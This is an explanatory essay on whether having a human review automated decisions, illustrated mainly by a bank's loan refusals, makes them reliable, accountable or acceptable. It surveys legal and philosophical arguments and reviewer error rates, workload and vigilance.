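# Whether keeping humans in the loop makes automated decisions trustworthy

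## What does keeping a human in the loop mean, and what makes a decision trustworthy?

Keeping a "human in the loop" means having a person take part in a decision that a computer would otherwise make alone. For example, someone applies for a loan, and the bank's scoring program calculates a credit score from her application and payment history. The score falls below the bank's threshold, so the program recommends refusal. An employee opens the case, reads the recommendation, confirms it and signs the letter. If the applicant objects that a computer turned her down, the bank can answer that an employee made the decision. That may be true, but she learns very little from it without knowing what the employee did before signing.

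The phrase "human in the loop" comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person has to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses become material for further training. A bank that has an employee confirm refusals may want the employee to catch mistakes, authorise the decision, or supply corrections for retraining the program. An employee can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. Lawmakers have mostly had catching mistakes in mind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policy documents that require or advise human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. He found that they rest on the assumption that people are able to provide this oversight.

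### In, on and out of the loop

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". This includes a doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic tool, a pilot who shares the flying with an autopilot, and a commander who declines a target that an algorithm recommends. The definition sets no standard of competence, so it also includes an employee who signs whatever appears on the screen. This is deliberate, because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do what the law requires of them, and a definition limited to effective people would leave those cases out. Other scholars count a person only if she has some meaningful influence on the result.

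Crootof and colleagues also count as in the loop people whom others describe as "on" the loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish being in the loop from being on it by what happens if the person does nothing. If the bank's refusals cannot go out until an employee confirms them, the employee is in the loop. If the refusals go out automatically while an employee watches a dashboard and can stop one, the employee is on the loop. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. A widely used scale of automation puts these arrangements on neighbouring steps. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux hold that the person's role changes in kind between those steps, although the scale presents the change as one more increment. Under their test, a compulsory sign-off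 keeps a person in the loop however routine it has become.

Humans are out of the loop (some writers prefer "off the loop") when nobody reviews the decision or can intervene in it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a company whose software scans applicants' résumés and video interviews and rejects those who don't meet its criteria, with no one reviewing the results.

Crootof and colleagues call their own definition misleading because it directs attention to one person at one moment, while people are involved throughout any automated system. In the bank, people chose the past loans the program would learn from, decided which facts about an applicant should count, and set the threshold. Whoever moves the threshold may change more outcomes in an afternoon than the signing employee does in a year. A regulator who looks only at the employee will leave those other choices unregulated,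 and the employee can do only what her time, her training and the information on her screen allow.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on what counts as part of the decision. Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with an elevator. If the task is moving the cabin to the requested floor, there has been no human in the loop since elevator operators disappeared. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and does most of the deciding. Credit scoring has the same ambiguity. In the *SCHUFA* case, which Baum and Laux cite, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. On that view, the decision about an applicant may already have been made by the time the employee opens the applicant's case.

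One response is to extend the loop to requirements, design, development, deployment, operation and governance, as *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) does. This includes the people whom the narrow definition leaves out. But people design every system, so every system would then have a human in the loop, and the loan applicant would no longer learn anything about her own case from the phrase.

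Giving the wider kind of control a separate name avoids the problem. Green uses "human oversight" for judgment exercised when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, and "institutional oversight" for control over whether and how an organisation uses the system. Under his proposal, a government agency would first have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not start using the algorithm without approval. In the bank example, institutional oversight would come from a risk committee or financial regulator that could forbid the scoring program or order changes to it without reviewing individual applications.

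The term "oversight" has no settled meaning. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) apply it to a radiologist who corrects a single computer-generated report, a designer who watches for declining accuracy over many cases, and a compliance officer who orders retraining. Only the radiologist is reviewing a single decision. The other two are doing something closer to Green's institutional oversight, and evidence that their work succeeds would not show that the radiologist's does.

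### Three senses of "trustworthy"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. A loan applicant may trust a bank that does not deserve it, or distrust one that does. But saying that a decision to refuse a loan "deserves trust" can mean at least three things, and people arguing about human review often switch between them.

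Calling a decision trustworthy can mean that it is reliable. Strictly, reliability describes a procedure rather than a single decision, since a single refusal may be right by luck. It is how often the bank's procedure gets decisions right under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a program that scores salaried applicants accurately may do badly with people whose income varies from month to month.

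Keeping a human in the loop can also mean that someone answers for the decision. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) defines one party as accountable to another for some conduct if it owes the other a justification and may face a sanction if the other finds that justification inadequate. His example is a bank customer whose loan application an automated system has denied. She demands an explanation, and the bank describes how its system works and why the system suits the purpose. If she rejects the account, the bank may have to revise the decision, have a person process it again, or accept a penalty. Accountability is part of the appeal of a human decision-maker. People make mistakes and have biases, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) concedes, but we can at least demand their reasons and hold them accountable.

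A trustworthy decision can also mean one that the person affected has reason to accept. Binns mentions online lenders who look at how fast an applicant scrolls through their website and whether she uses capital letters correctly on the form, because both correlate with creditworthiness. Even if the score is quite accurate and the lender is willing to defend it in public, the applicant can object that her capital letters are not a proper reason to refuse her a loan. Binns argues that accountability becomes a formality if the lender's standards settle the matter, but that if the applicant's standards do, anyone with unusual enough views can reject even an accurate and responsible system. His solution is public reason, the idea from political philosophy that those who hold power over others should justify its use by principles that all reasonable people could share. This leaves open which principles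 those are, and reasonable people could probably disagree about the capital letters, but it explains why the applicant can have a legitimate complaint about a statistically correct refusal.

The employee's signature affects these three differently. If she signs refusals all day without opening a file, each refusal is exactly as accurate as the program's recommendation, and if one recommendation in ten is wrong, one letter in ten is wrong. Her signature doesn't make the decisions more reliable, but it does make someone answerable for them, because the applicant has a name to complain about and the bank has a person to discipline.

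But an employee who does not know why the score was low can only repeat that it was low, which is hardly a justification in Binns's sense. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, and this employee would be in that position. Conversely, a very accurate program would be reliable but unaccountable if nobody behind it owed the applicant an explanation.

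The signature may well change how the applicant feels about the refusal, but feeling trust is poor evidence that a decision is trustworthy. In her TEDxHousesofParliament talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues for "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy", rather than simply more trust. She gives the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. Green has a similar worry about human review. He thinks that policies requiring it create a false sense of security, under which governments adopt algorithms they should have rejected.

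### What the word "loop" hides

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) partly blame the phrase "human in the loop" itself. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", to mean language that presents a system in the best possible light and leaves out the uncomfortable facts. In their view, "human in the loop" now does this for many systems that make or recommend decisions, because it suggests safety without specifying what the person does.

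Their argument depends on two meanings of "loop". When a colleague copies someone into an email to keep him in the loop, he receives information and nobody normally expects him to act. In a control loop, such as those engineers drew decades ago for remotely operated machines, signals travel from sensors to a controller, and instructions travel back to the motors. A person placed in that loop controls the machine. Wilson and colleagues point out that a decision system usually has no such return path. The bank's program draws on the application form and on payment records from various places, and the refusal does not flow back to those sources. An employee who merely sees each recommendation is therefore in the loop in the email sense, but an applicant who hears that a human is "in the loop" may well imagine someone controlling the decision.

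The metaphor also hides important differences. One bank might show its employee the score and ask whether she agrees, while another might have her judge the application from the file before she sees the score. Both could say they have a human in the loop. Wilson and colleagues say a description of such a system should include whether the person or the machine contributes first, whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it, and how much their information overlaps. Baum and Laux also ask whether the person's judgment is independent, meaning that she could have reached it without the system. The employee who starts from the file could have, but if the other employee sees only the score, she has no judgment of her own to compare with it.

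Wilson and colleagues accept the loop metaphor only for remote control, where the return path exists, and for interactive machine learning, in which people give feedback, the program improves, and the cycle repeats. They stress, however, that nobody designs such learning loops to provide oversight. Banks also have a loop of this sort, since they learn from repayments and adjust their scoring programs, but it runs through the people who build the program and bypasses the employee who signs.

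Their case is stronger against loose use of "in the loop" than against the phrase itself. Under the test that Baum and Laux propose, the phrase means only that nothing goes out until the person acts, whether or not she checks anything first.

### Describing what a reviewer does

Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and whether there is any evidence for it. Two rates help measure that effect. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, and the false-override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewer corrects 40 of the wrong ones but also reverses 18 of the 900 correct ones. The catch rate is 40 percent and the false-override rate is 2 percent. Neither rate means much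 alone, since a reviewer who reversed every recommendation would catch every error. Whether the review helps on balance depends on both rates and on the system's own error rate.

Rubber-stamping, which means approving a machine's output without examining it, puts both rates at zero. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, and it can affect people who do examine the case. An employee may read the whole file, notice a payslip showing that the program used the wrong income, and still confirm the refusal because she assumes the program accounted for something she cannot see. Requiring employees to read every file would stop rubber-stamping but might not reduce automation bias.

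For loans, the catch rate is also hard to measure. A bank can easily establish afterwards that an income figure was wrong, but usually not that a forecast was. It can count the borrowers who defaulted, but the applicants it refused never get the chance to show that they would have repaid. An employee could therefore sign refusals for years without anyone knowing how many mistakes she had let through.

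## Why keep a human in the decision at all?

The most familiar reason to have an employee confirm a bank's refusals is to catch the program's mistakes, but the bank or its regulator might want her there even if she never caught one. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop can play, often several at once. Only some of these roles depend on her making decisions more accurate.

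| Role | Example | Does it depend on better accuracy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective | A doctor knows that her patient refuses blood transfusions and adjusts a risk estimate that assumes he would accept one. | Yes |
| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a nosedive. | Only when the machine fails |
| Justificatory | A judge explains the length of a sentence, so that the defendant can decide whether to contest it. | No, but she must know the real reasons |
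| Dignitary | A defendant faces another person and not just a risk score. | No |
| Accountability | A physician who is free to reject a program's recommendation answers for the treatment. | No, but blame is fair only if she had real power over the result |
| Stand-in | A reviewer's presence shows the public that regulators have responded to worries about automation. | No |
| Friction | Traders must approve each trade, which slows down high-frequency trading. | No |
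| "Warm body" | Truckers keep their jobs after trucks can drive themselves. | No |
| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software and translates its jargon. | Only so far as she enters the details correctly |

The powers a person needs depend on her role. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To justify decisions, she must understand how the system reached them, but she need not be able to change them. If an organisation only wants someone to take the blame, Crootof and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for her to be present, even if she has no power.

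Organisations and professions don't always admit which role they want the human to play. Crootof and colleagues note that people often defend jobs by talking about errors. Doctors who want to keep their jobs, for example, can easily argue that patients need them to check the software. There is also a serious case for protecting jobs openly, which Crootof and colleagues take from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. He argues that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves. But if the stated worry is errors, a regulator could also require better software, and it should find out whether the doctors it protects injure more patients than the software would alone.

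### Mistakes and unusual cases

The argument from error correction is easiest to make where the software is bad. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. The system flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and charged them with fraud. If they didn't reply, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that 93 percent of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a person had reviewed the case. The two figures may not be comparable, since the reviewed cases could have been easier, and an error rate of 44 percent is still terrible. After a class-action lawsuit, the state nevertheless committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

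Michigan could also have repaired or scrapped MIDAS, and a good enough replacement would have left reviewers with little to correct. Unusual cases provide a more durable argument for keeping a human involved. Suppose a loan applicant missed four payments while she was in hospital. Her file contains the missed payments but not the hospital stay, which a person can learn about by talking to her. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable facts, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. They also warn that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. The missing facts are therefore a stronger reason to have somebody talk to the applicant than to have somebody review her score.

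The bank could add a question about hospital stays to its form, but the next applicant may have missed her payments for another reason that nobody thought to ask about. More questions narrow the group of past borrowers she is compared with, but the program still judges her by how other people behaved. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, objects to this. What he calls individual justice requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them, and he argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a similar argument about courts. She argues that predictive algorithms get their authority from facts about populations, whereas the law has traditionally claimed authority for its picture of a person because somebody evaluated that person carefully.

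Individual justice requires more than accuracy. A program could predict repayment better than any loan officer without ever assessing an applicant on her own merits, so a supporter of individual justice would object even to a program that was nearly always right. The hospital example makes the argument look like one about accuracy because the employee learns something that wasn't in the program's data.

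But loan officers generalise too. An officer who believes the hospital story probably does so because similar stories have turned out to be true. If individual justice rules out all generalisation, hardly any human decision achieves it. A more modest claim, which also seems right to methodical sceptics, is that a person can notice that the purpose of a rule does not apply to the case in front of her. Missed payments matter to a lender because they usually predict more missed payments, but those caused by an illness that is over may not.

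Individual judgment also has drawbacks. Binns recognises that institutions may apply human judgment to some people's cases and not others'. Crootof and colleagues add that if reviewers tailor every case, the system loses the advantage of treating like cases alike. They also point out that a reviewer who makes mistakes can make an accurate algorithm's results worse.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a way to limit these costs by judging a data-driven rule on three factors: individualization, uncertainty and harm. A bank could use them to decide which applicants most need a person's attention. An applicant with an ordinary file who wants a small overdraft may not need much. Someone who could lose her home, and about whom the program has little relevant data, has a much stronger claim. The paper also points out that we know what due care means for a human decision-maker,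 but that it is unclear what it would mean for a rule.

### Dignity and the right to a human decision

Some people object to a machine deciding their case even if it decides correctly. They say this treats a person as an object, a collection of data. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the objection. In the strong version, having a human decide itself shows respect. In the weak version, the human shows respect by doing something useful for the person affected, such as listening to her or letting her contest the result. An employee who signs a refusal without opening the file does nothing useful for that person, so the weak version gives no reason to involve him, and it is hard to see much respect in his signature even under the strong version.

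The dignitary argument does not depend on accuracy, and following it may even mean accepting less accurate decisions. Crootof and colleagues suggest that even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better than judges, the value of having a person hear and explain the case might justify keeping a judge at the centre of sentencing. They would not extend this argument to decisions where no one's dignity is at stake, such as an automated defence system shooting down an incoming missile.

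In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines whether arguments like these justify such a legal right, which European data protection law already grants in some form. He discusses state decisions that give people benefits or coerce them. He takes the worries seriously, citing Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for federal housing assistance failed because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. But he also describes Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and returned the decisions to people, who found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

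Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the quality of the reasoning behind a decision, and harmful effects on society, especially on the distribution of power. He concludes that none is sufficient. On accuracy, he argues that humans also make errors, and that we have no reason to prefer those errors unless machine errors are harder to fix. He says we should aim for "better machines rather than their substitution with humans", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024).

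Huq would therefore give people a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if the predicted frequencies match the real ones, so that about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted default risk of 20 percent do default. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality. He accepts that machines should not decide everything. For example, an employer should not use a machine to evaluate workers if nothing measurable corresponds to good performance in their job. He also excludes decisions that require moral judgment. That seems to allow a machine to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, but not to decide what punishment the defendant deserves.

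A right to a human decision could make decisions worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* imagines an appeals process for students' grades. If most appeals come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks, and the people hearing them make mistakes, the process could increase the number of wrong grades. The essay recommends reviewing the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases. People often want a human to decide, but this is weak evidence that a human would decide better. Woods's *Robophobia* argues that people routinely prefer humans to machines that perform better, whether on the roads, in hospitals or in court.

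These are good objections to the claim that human decisions are more accurate, but they are less convincing against the weak version of the dignitary argument. Telling an applicant that her score was well calibrated does not answer her complaint that nobody listened to her. And even a well-calibrated system will sometimes flag the wrong Catherine Taylor, who will then need somebody with the power to reopen her case. But that person can step in after the machine has decided. Huq himself suggests that claims about a right to a human decision are really about when people take part, since people help make every machine decision possible. Taylor's case supports a right to reach a person who can fix a mistake, but it doesn't show that an official should confirm every background check.

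### Whose judgment does oversight protect?

Taylor's case also raises the question of whom human oversight is supposed to help. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that work on human oversight usually centres on the professional who operates the system. Researchers ask whether a judge, physician or caseworker relies on the machine too much, and designers change the screen to make that professional think harder. Ji thinks it matters just as much whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand, question and reshape it.

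Better training might help the bank employee resist the program's recommendation, but the applicant could still be unable to find out which facts counted against her or to explain why one of them was misleading. Giving her an appointment might help more with that than giving the employee a better dashboard.

Ji's criticism fits research on overreliance better than the whole case for human involvement, because the dignitary and justificatory arguments do start from the person judged. But Ji also sees a limit in giving people ways to reverse an unfavourable decision, since these usually tell an applicant how to reach a target that the system's designers have already fixed. She may learn how to raise her score without being able to dispute whether it measures anything that should matter. This complaint doesn't rest on accuracy either, and an employee who only reviews scores cannot do much about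 it.

### The responsibility gap

Another argument for human involvement is that somebody must be responsible when a machine causes harm. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible. He starts from the principle that we can justly hold someone responsible only if she had enough control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.

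With ordinary products, we can usually use this principle to decide whom to blame. The manufacturer specifies how the product behaves, and the user accepts responsibility by using it on those terms. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because exploding isn't something a user can expect a candle to do.

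A machine that keeps learning after it is sold does not fit this division. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not predict this because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and the user had no control over those settings. The mistake may not even be a defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

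The obvious remedy is to have a human expert check the machine's output and take responsibility for it. Matthias calls this the "trivial solution" in a footnote. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist could check every diagnosis, he says, nobody would need the program. He also thinks supervision is impossible when a machine works too fast for a person to follow or has information the person lacks.

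This argument is too hasty for banks, which use scoring programs even where they have employees who could assess applications. Still, an employee who assessed every file properly would use up most of the time the program was meant to save, and one who merely signs has no more control than Matthias's executive. The responsibility gap may also be narrower than Matthias suggests. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts if it failed to warn buyers of the dangers. Similarly, a bank that knows how often its program makes mistakes can be held responsible for using it, even if it could not have predicted a particular mistake. Philosophers still dispute whether responsibility gaps exist at all.

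### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which many states and campaigners supported the principle before anyone had a detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what kind of control would keep people responsible, and argue that being in the loop is not enough. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have too little information, or too few options, to control what happens. Even someone whose choices affect the outcome may not understand what the system can do, or may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances.

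Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, roughly, a person is responsible for an action if she could recognise and respond to reasons and the decision was genuinely her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for a system, which they call tracking and tracing. The system includes the people and institutions around the technology as well as the software.

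**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, divides this into identifying the reasons that matter, weighing them and acting on the result. In the paper's example, a passenger in an automated car wants to get home in time for a football game. The car should take account of that, but also of his wish to arrive safely and of the traffic laws, even if he wouldn't mind ignoring a stop sign.

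One can test whether the bank's process tracks a reason by changing the reason and seeing whether the decision changes with it. Suppose the bank's managers agree that a hospital stay excuses missed payments. If an applicant with that excuse gets the same refusal as one without it, the process does not track the reason, even if an employee signs the refusal. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes *tracking* as a matter of how well a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, and not mainly of whether they cause each movement. Tracking therefore differs from the control a driver has over a steering wheel.

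**Tracing** requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and appreciate her own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Being able to influence the system is not enough. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* raises this issue about a pedestrian at a zebra crossing, who may affect what an automated car does without knowing how to respond if it misbehaves.

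An organisation also cannot satisfy the tracing condition just by declaring somebody responsible. Kozlovski says that the person must have the right training and that the technology must make it possible for her to act. He discusses Herbert, a human resources executive who rejects a job applicant called April because an accredited hiring system recommended it. The system made that recommendation because it was biased against Black women. Herbert had the final say, so his company can point to a human decision. But if he cannot find out why the system recommended rejecting April, he cannot give her a proper explanation, and it seems unfair to blame him for the bias.

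Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to approve each decision. Tracing could lead to a designer, or to a manager who understands the program's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for using it. A bank might therefore have meaningful human control with nobody in the loop, or lack it even though an employee signs every letter. Better tracking should reduce mistakes, because a system that ignores relevant reasons will tend to decide badly. Better tracing need not, since someone can understand exactly how often a program fails and take responsibility for every failure without making it more accurate.

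Kozlovski is concerned that the relevant reasons do not always favour a single option. One candidate may have more experience and another more promise, with no correct way to rank them. Better predictions would not settle such a case. This might be a further reason to involve a person, who can commit to a choice and defend it, although she would not make the decision more accurate.

### Trust and reliance

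Responsibility is also part of the argument that only people can be trustworthy. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone, which involves depending on their good will, from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant took his walks so regularly that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will.

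Mark Ryan applied this distinction to artificial intelligence in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He argued that we can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. If he is right, a bank that removes the last person from a lending decision leaves the applicant with nobody in it to trust. A loan officer who promises to read an applicant's file has an obligation to the applicant and wrongs them by signing without reading it, whereas a program that skips part of the file has only malfunctioned.

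These reasons don't depend on the officer being more accurate than the program, so they do little to answer doubts about accuracy. If she reads every file in good faith and changes nothing, the applicants whom the program wrongly refused have someone to hold responsible, but they still don't have their loans. Her good faith may even do some harm if it leads applicants to believe that someone has caught any mistakes, and they don't appeal as a result.

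A defender of the argument could reply that trust matters not because it reduces errors but because we value dealing with people who can apologise, explain themselves and try to put things right, as the officer can. This reasonably explains why someone might prefer a human lender, but it doesn't require the officer to confirm each decision. The applicant could also trust the managers who chose the program and can stop using it. Ryan worried that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it, and most of those people don't take part in individual decisions. If the bank offers the officer as a safeguard against wrong refusals, the applicant needs to know how many of them she catches.

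## Can a human reviewer make up for an unreliable system?

Whether the loan officer's review makes the bank's decisions more accurate depends on her catch rate, her false-override rate and the program's own error rate. The calculation is easiest for a decision with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, since anyone who changes a wrong answer must then arrive at the right one. Call the system's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate d and her false-override rate f. A share e of the cases start out wrong, and she leaves a fraction 1 − d of them uncorrected. The other 1 − e start out right, and she spoils a fraction f of them. The error rate after review is therefore:

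e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a system gets a share e of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share d of those errors but wrongly changes a share f of the correct decisions. Review reduces the error rate only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f, meaning she removes more errors than she adds.

The table shows the results for a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of correct outputs. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study.

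| System's error rate | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Error rate after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 12% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| 10% | 4% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 4.95% | 5.35% |

Review almost halves the errors of the worst program, but the bank still gets about one decision in six wrong. Review makes the best program's errors more than five times as common. That program produces 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, so overriding even a few percent of the correct ones introduces more errors than the reviewer catches. Her review leaves the error rate unchanged when the program's error rate is f/(d + f), or about 7.7 percent. To improve the program with a 1 percent error rate while catching the same share of errors, she would have to override fewer than about 0.6 percent of its correct outputs.

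Some models leave out false overrides, in which the reviewer changes a correct decision to a wrong one. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives the accuracy after review as 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the AI's error rate and q is the probability that the reviewer corrects an error. Under this formula, review can never lower accuracy. That is reasonable if the reviewer can confirm an error before she changes anything, for example by phoning an employer about an applicant's income, but not if she has to rely on her judgment.

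Both formulas count every error equally, but Crootof and colleagues note that false positives and false negatives often differ in seriousness. If an uncorrected error did ten times as much harm as a false override, the reviewer in the table would be worth having even for the program with a 1 percent error rate. In every 100 cases, she would prevent as much harm as 6 false overrides cause, and she would make about 5 false overrides.

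### When people and machines make the same mistakes

A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on whether she tends to err on the same cases as the program. If an applicant submits a forged payslip, the program will use the false income, and an employee who reads the same file probably will too.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much human and AI mistakes overlap on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether a plan of action is unsafe. Groups of three people, working without help, answered 62.5 percent correctly, and Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, answered 65.3 percent correctly. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the groups were right only 36.7 percent of the time, compared with about 62.5 percent if their mistakes had been independent of Sonnet's.

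People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions, and Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5 percent, so always taking the people's answer would have given slightly worse results than using Sonnet alone. Always knowing which of the two to believe would have raised accuracy to 78 percent. People also had more to add than a second model, Google's Gemini, because their errors overlapped less with Sonnet's (a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Gemini). These figures may not carry over to a well-tested credit program, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes.

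*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds a similar overlap in forecasting, where the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. The researchers tried to reverse the correlation with different prompts, such as asking the models to predict and correct human errors, but succeeded in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. It may be easier to give the reviewer information that the program lacks. An employee who phones the employer can discover the forged payslip even if she reasons much as the program does.

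### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this low-prevalence effect in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent. People then missed 30 percent of targets, up from 7 percent. Targets can be even rarer in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cases of breast cancer per 1,000 women screened in North America.

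*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people can tell them from other things about as well as when targets are common, but want more evidence before they report one. They therefore miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. The effect was not reliably smaller in radiologists and security officers than in novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published results may exaggerate the effect.

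Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. The two explanations may be compatible, since someone whose mind has wandered will probably report that nothing is there.

If machine errors behave like targets in a search, a reviewer's catch rate should fall as the program improves. But her false-override rate should fall too, so the last row of the table overstates the error rate after review. If she caught only 40 percent of the 1 percent program's errors but wrongly overrode only 0.4 percent of its correct outputs, the error rate after review would be 0.996 percent, just below the 1 percent without review.

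Loan officers seldom learn whether their decisions were right, which weakens the comparison with X-ray images. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people got this feedback after every search. They also discuss experiments without feedback, in which people sorting items into categories began to include more doubtful items in a category as it became rarer. If loan officers did the same, an officer working with a very accurate program might start to see mistakes in sound recommendations, and her false-override rate would go up. This is speculation about loan officers, but it is a reason to measure both rates again whenever the program improves.

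Keeping the officer alert by paying her for correct results becomes more expensive as the program improves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites Bastani and Cachon (2025), who showed that more reliable AI can make vigilance harder to reward. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* derives the more general result that if pay depends only on whether the final result is correct, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

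Suppose the officer would need $1 to make up for the effort of checking a case properly, and that checking catches 60 percent of errors. With the program that errs in 10 percent of cases, checking changes the result in 6 cases out of 100, so she needs a bonus of about $17 for each correct result to make it worthwhile. With the program that errs in 1 percent, she needs about $167.

### Reviewers run out of time

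Even an attentive reviewer may have too many cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, meaning that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If a bank has 1,000 recommendations a day and each needs six minutes, proper review takes 100 hours. With only 70 hours available, the reviewers could check 700 cases and accept the other 300 unchecked. Review would then lower the 30 percent program's error rate to about 20 percent, not 15.5 percent.

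Alternatively, they could spend about four minutes on every case. Naito cites evidence that when promotions reduced the hours patent examiners had for each application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the workload keeps compounding. In Naito's model, a workload that grows by 30 percent a year catches up with a doubling of review capacity in 2.6 years. The model is theoretical, and he applies it to places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit documents and AI makes them easy to write. A hospital that checks scans of its own patients may be able to keep up.

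If reviewers refuse to hurry, cases wait. Waits become long well before the workload exceeds capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. A reviewer who needs an average of six minutes per case can handle ten an hour. In the simplest queueing model, if she receives an average of eight an hour, each case waits an average of 24 minutes before she starts on it. If she receives nine and a half an hour, the average wait is almost two hours.

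*Queue & AI* (2026) presents a model in which AI reduces the average human time per task but can still lengthen the average wait in the queue, because the occasional failures take so long to fix.

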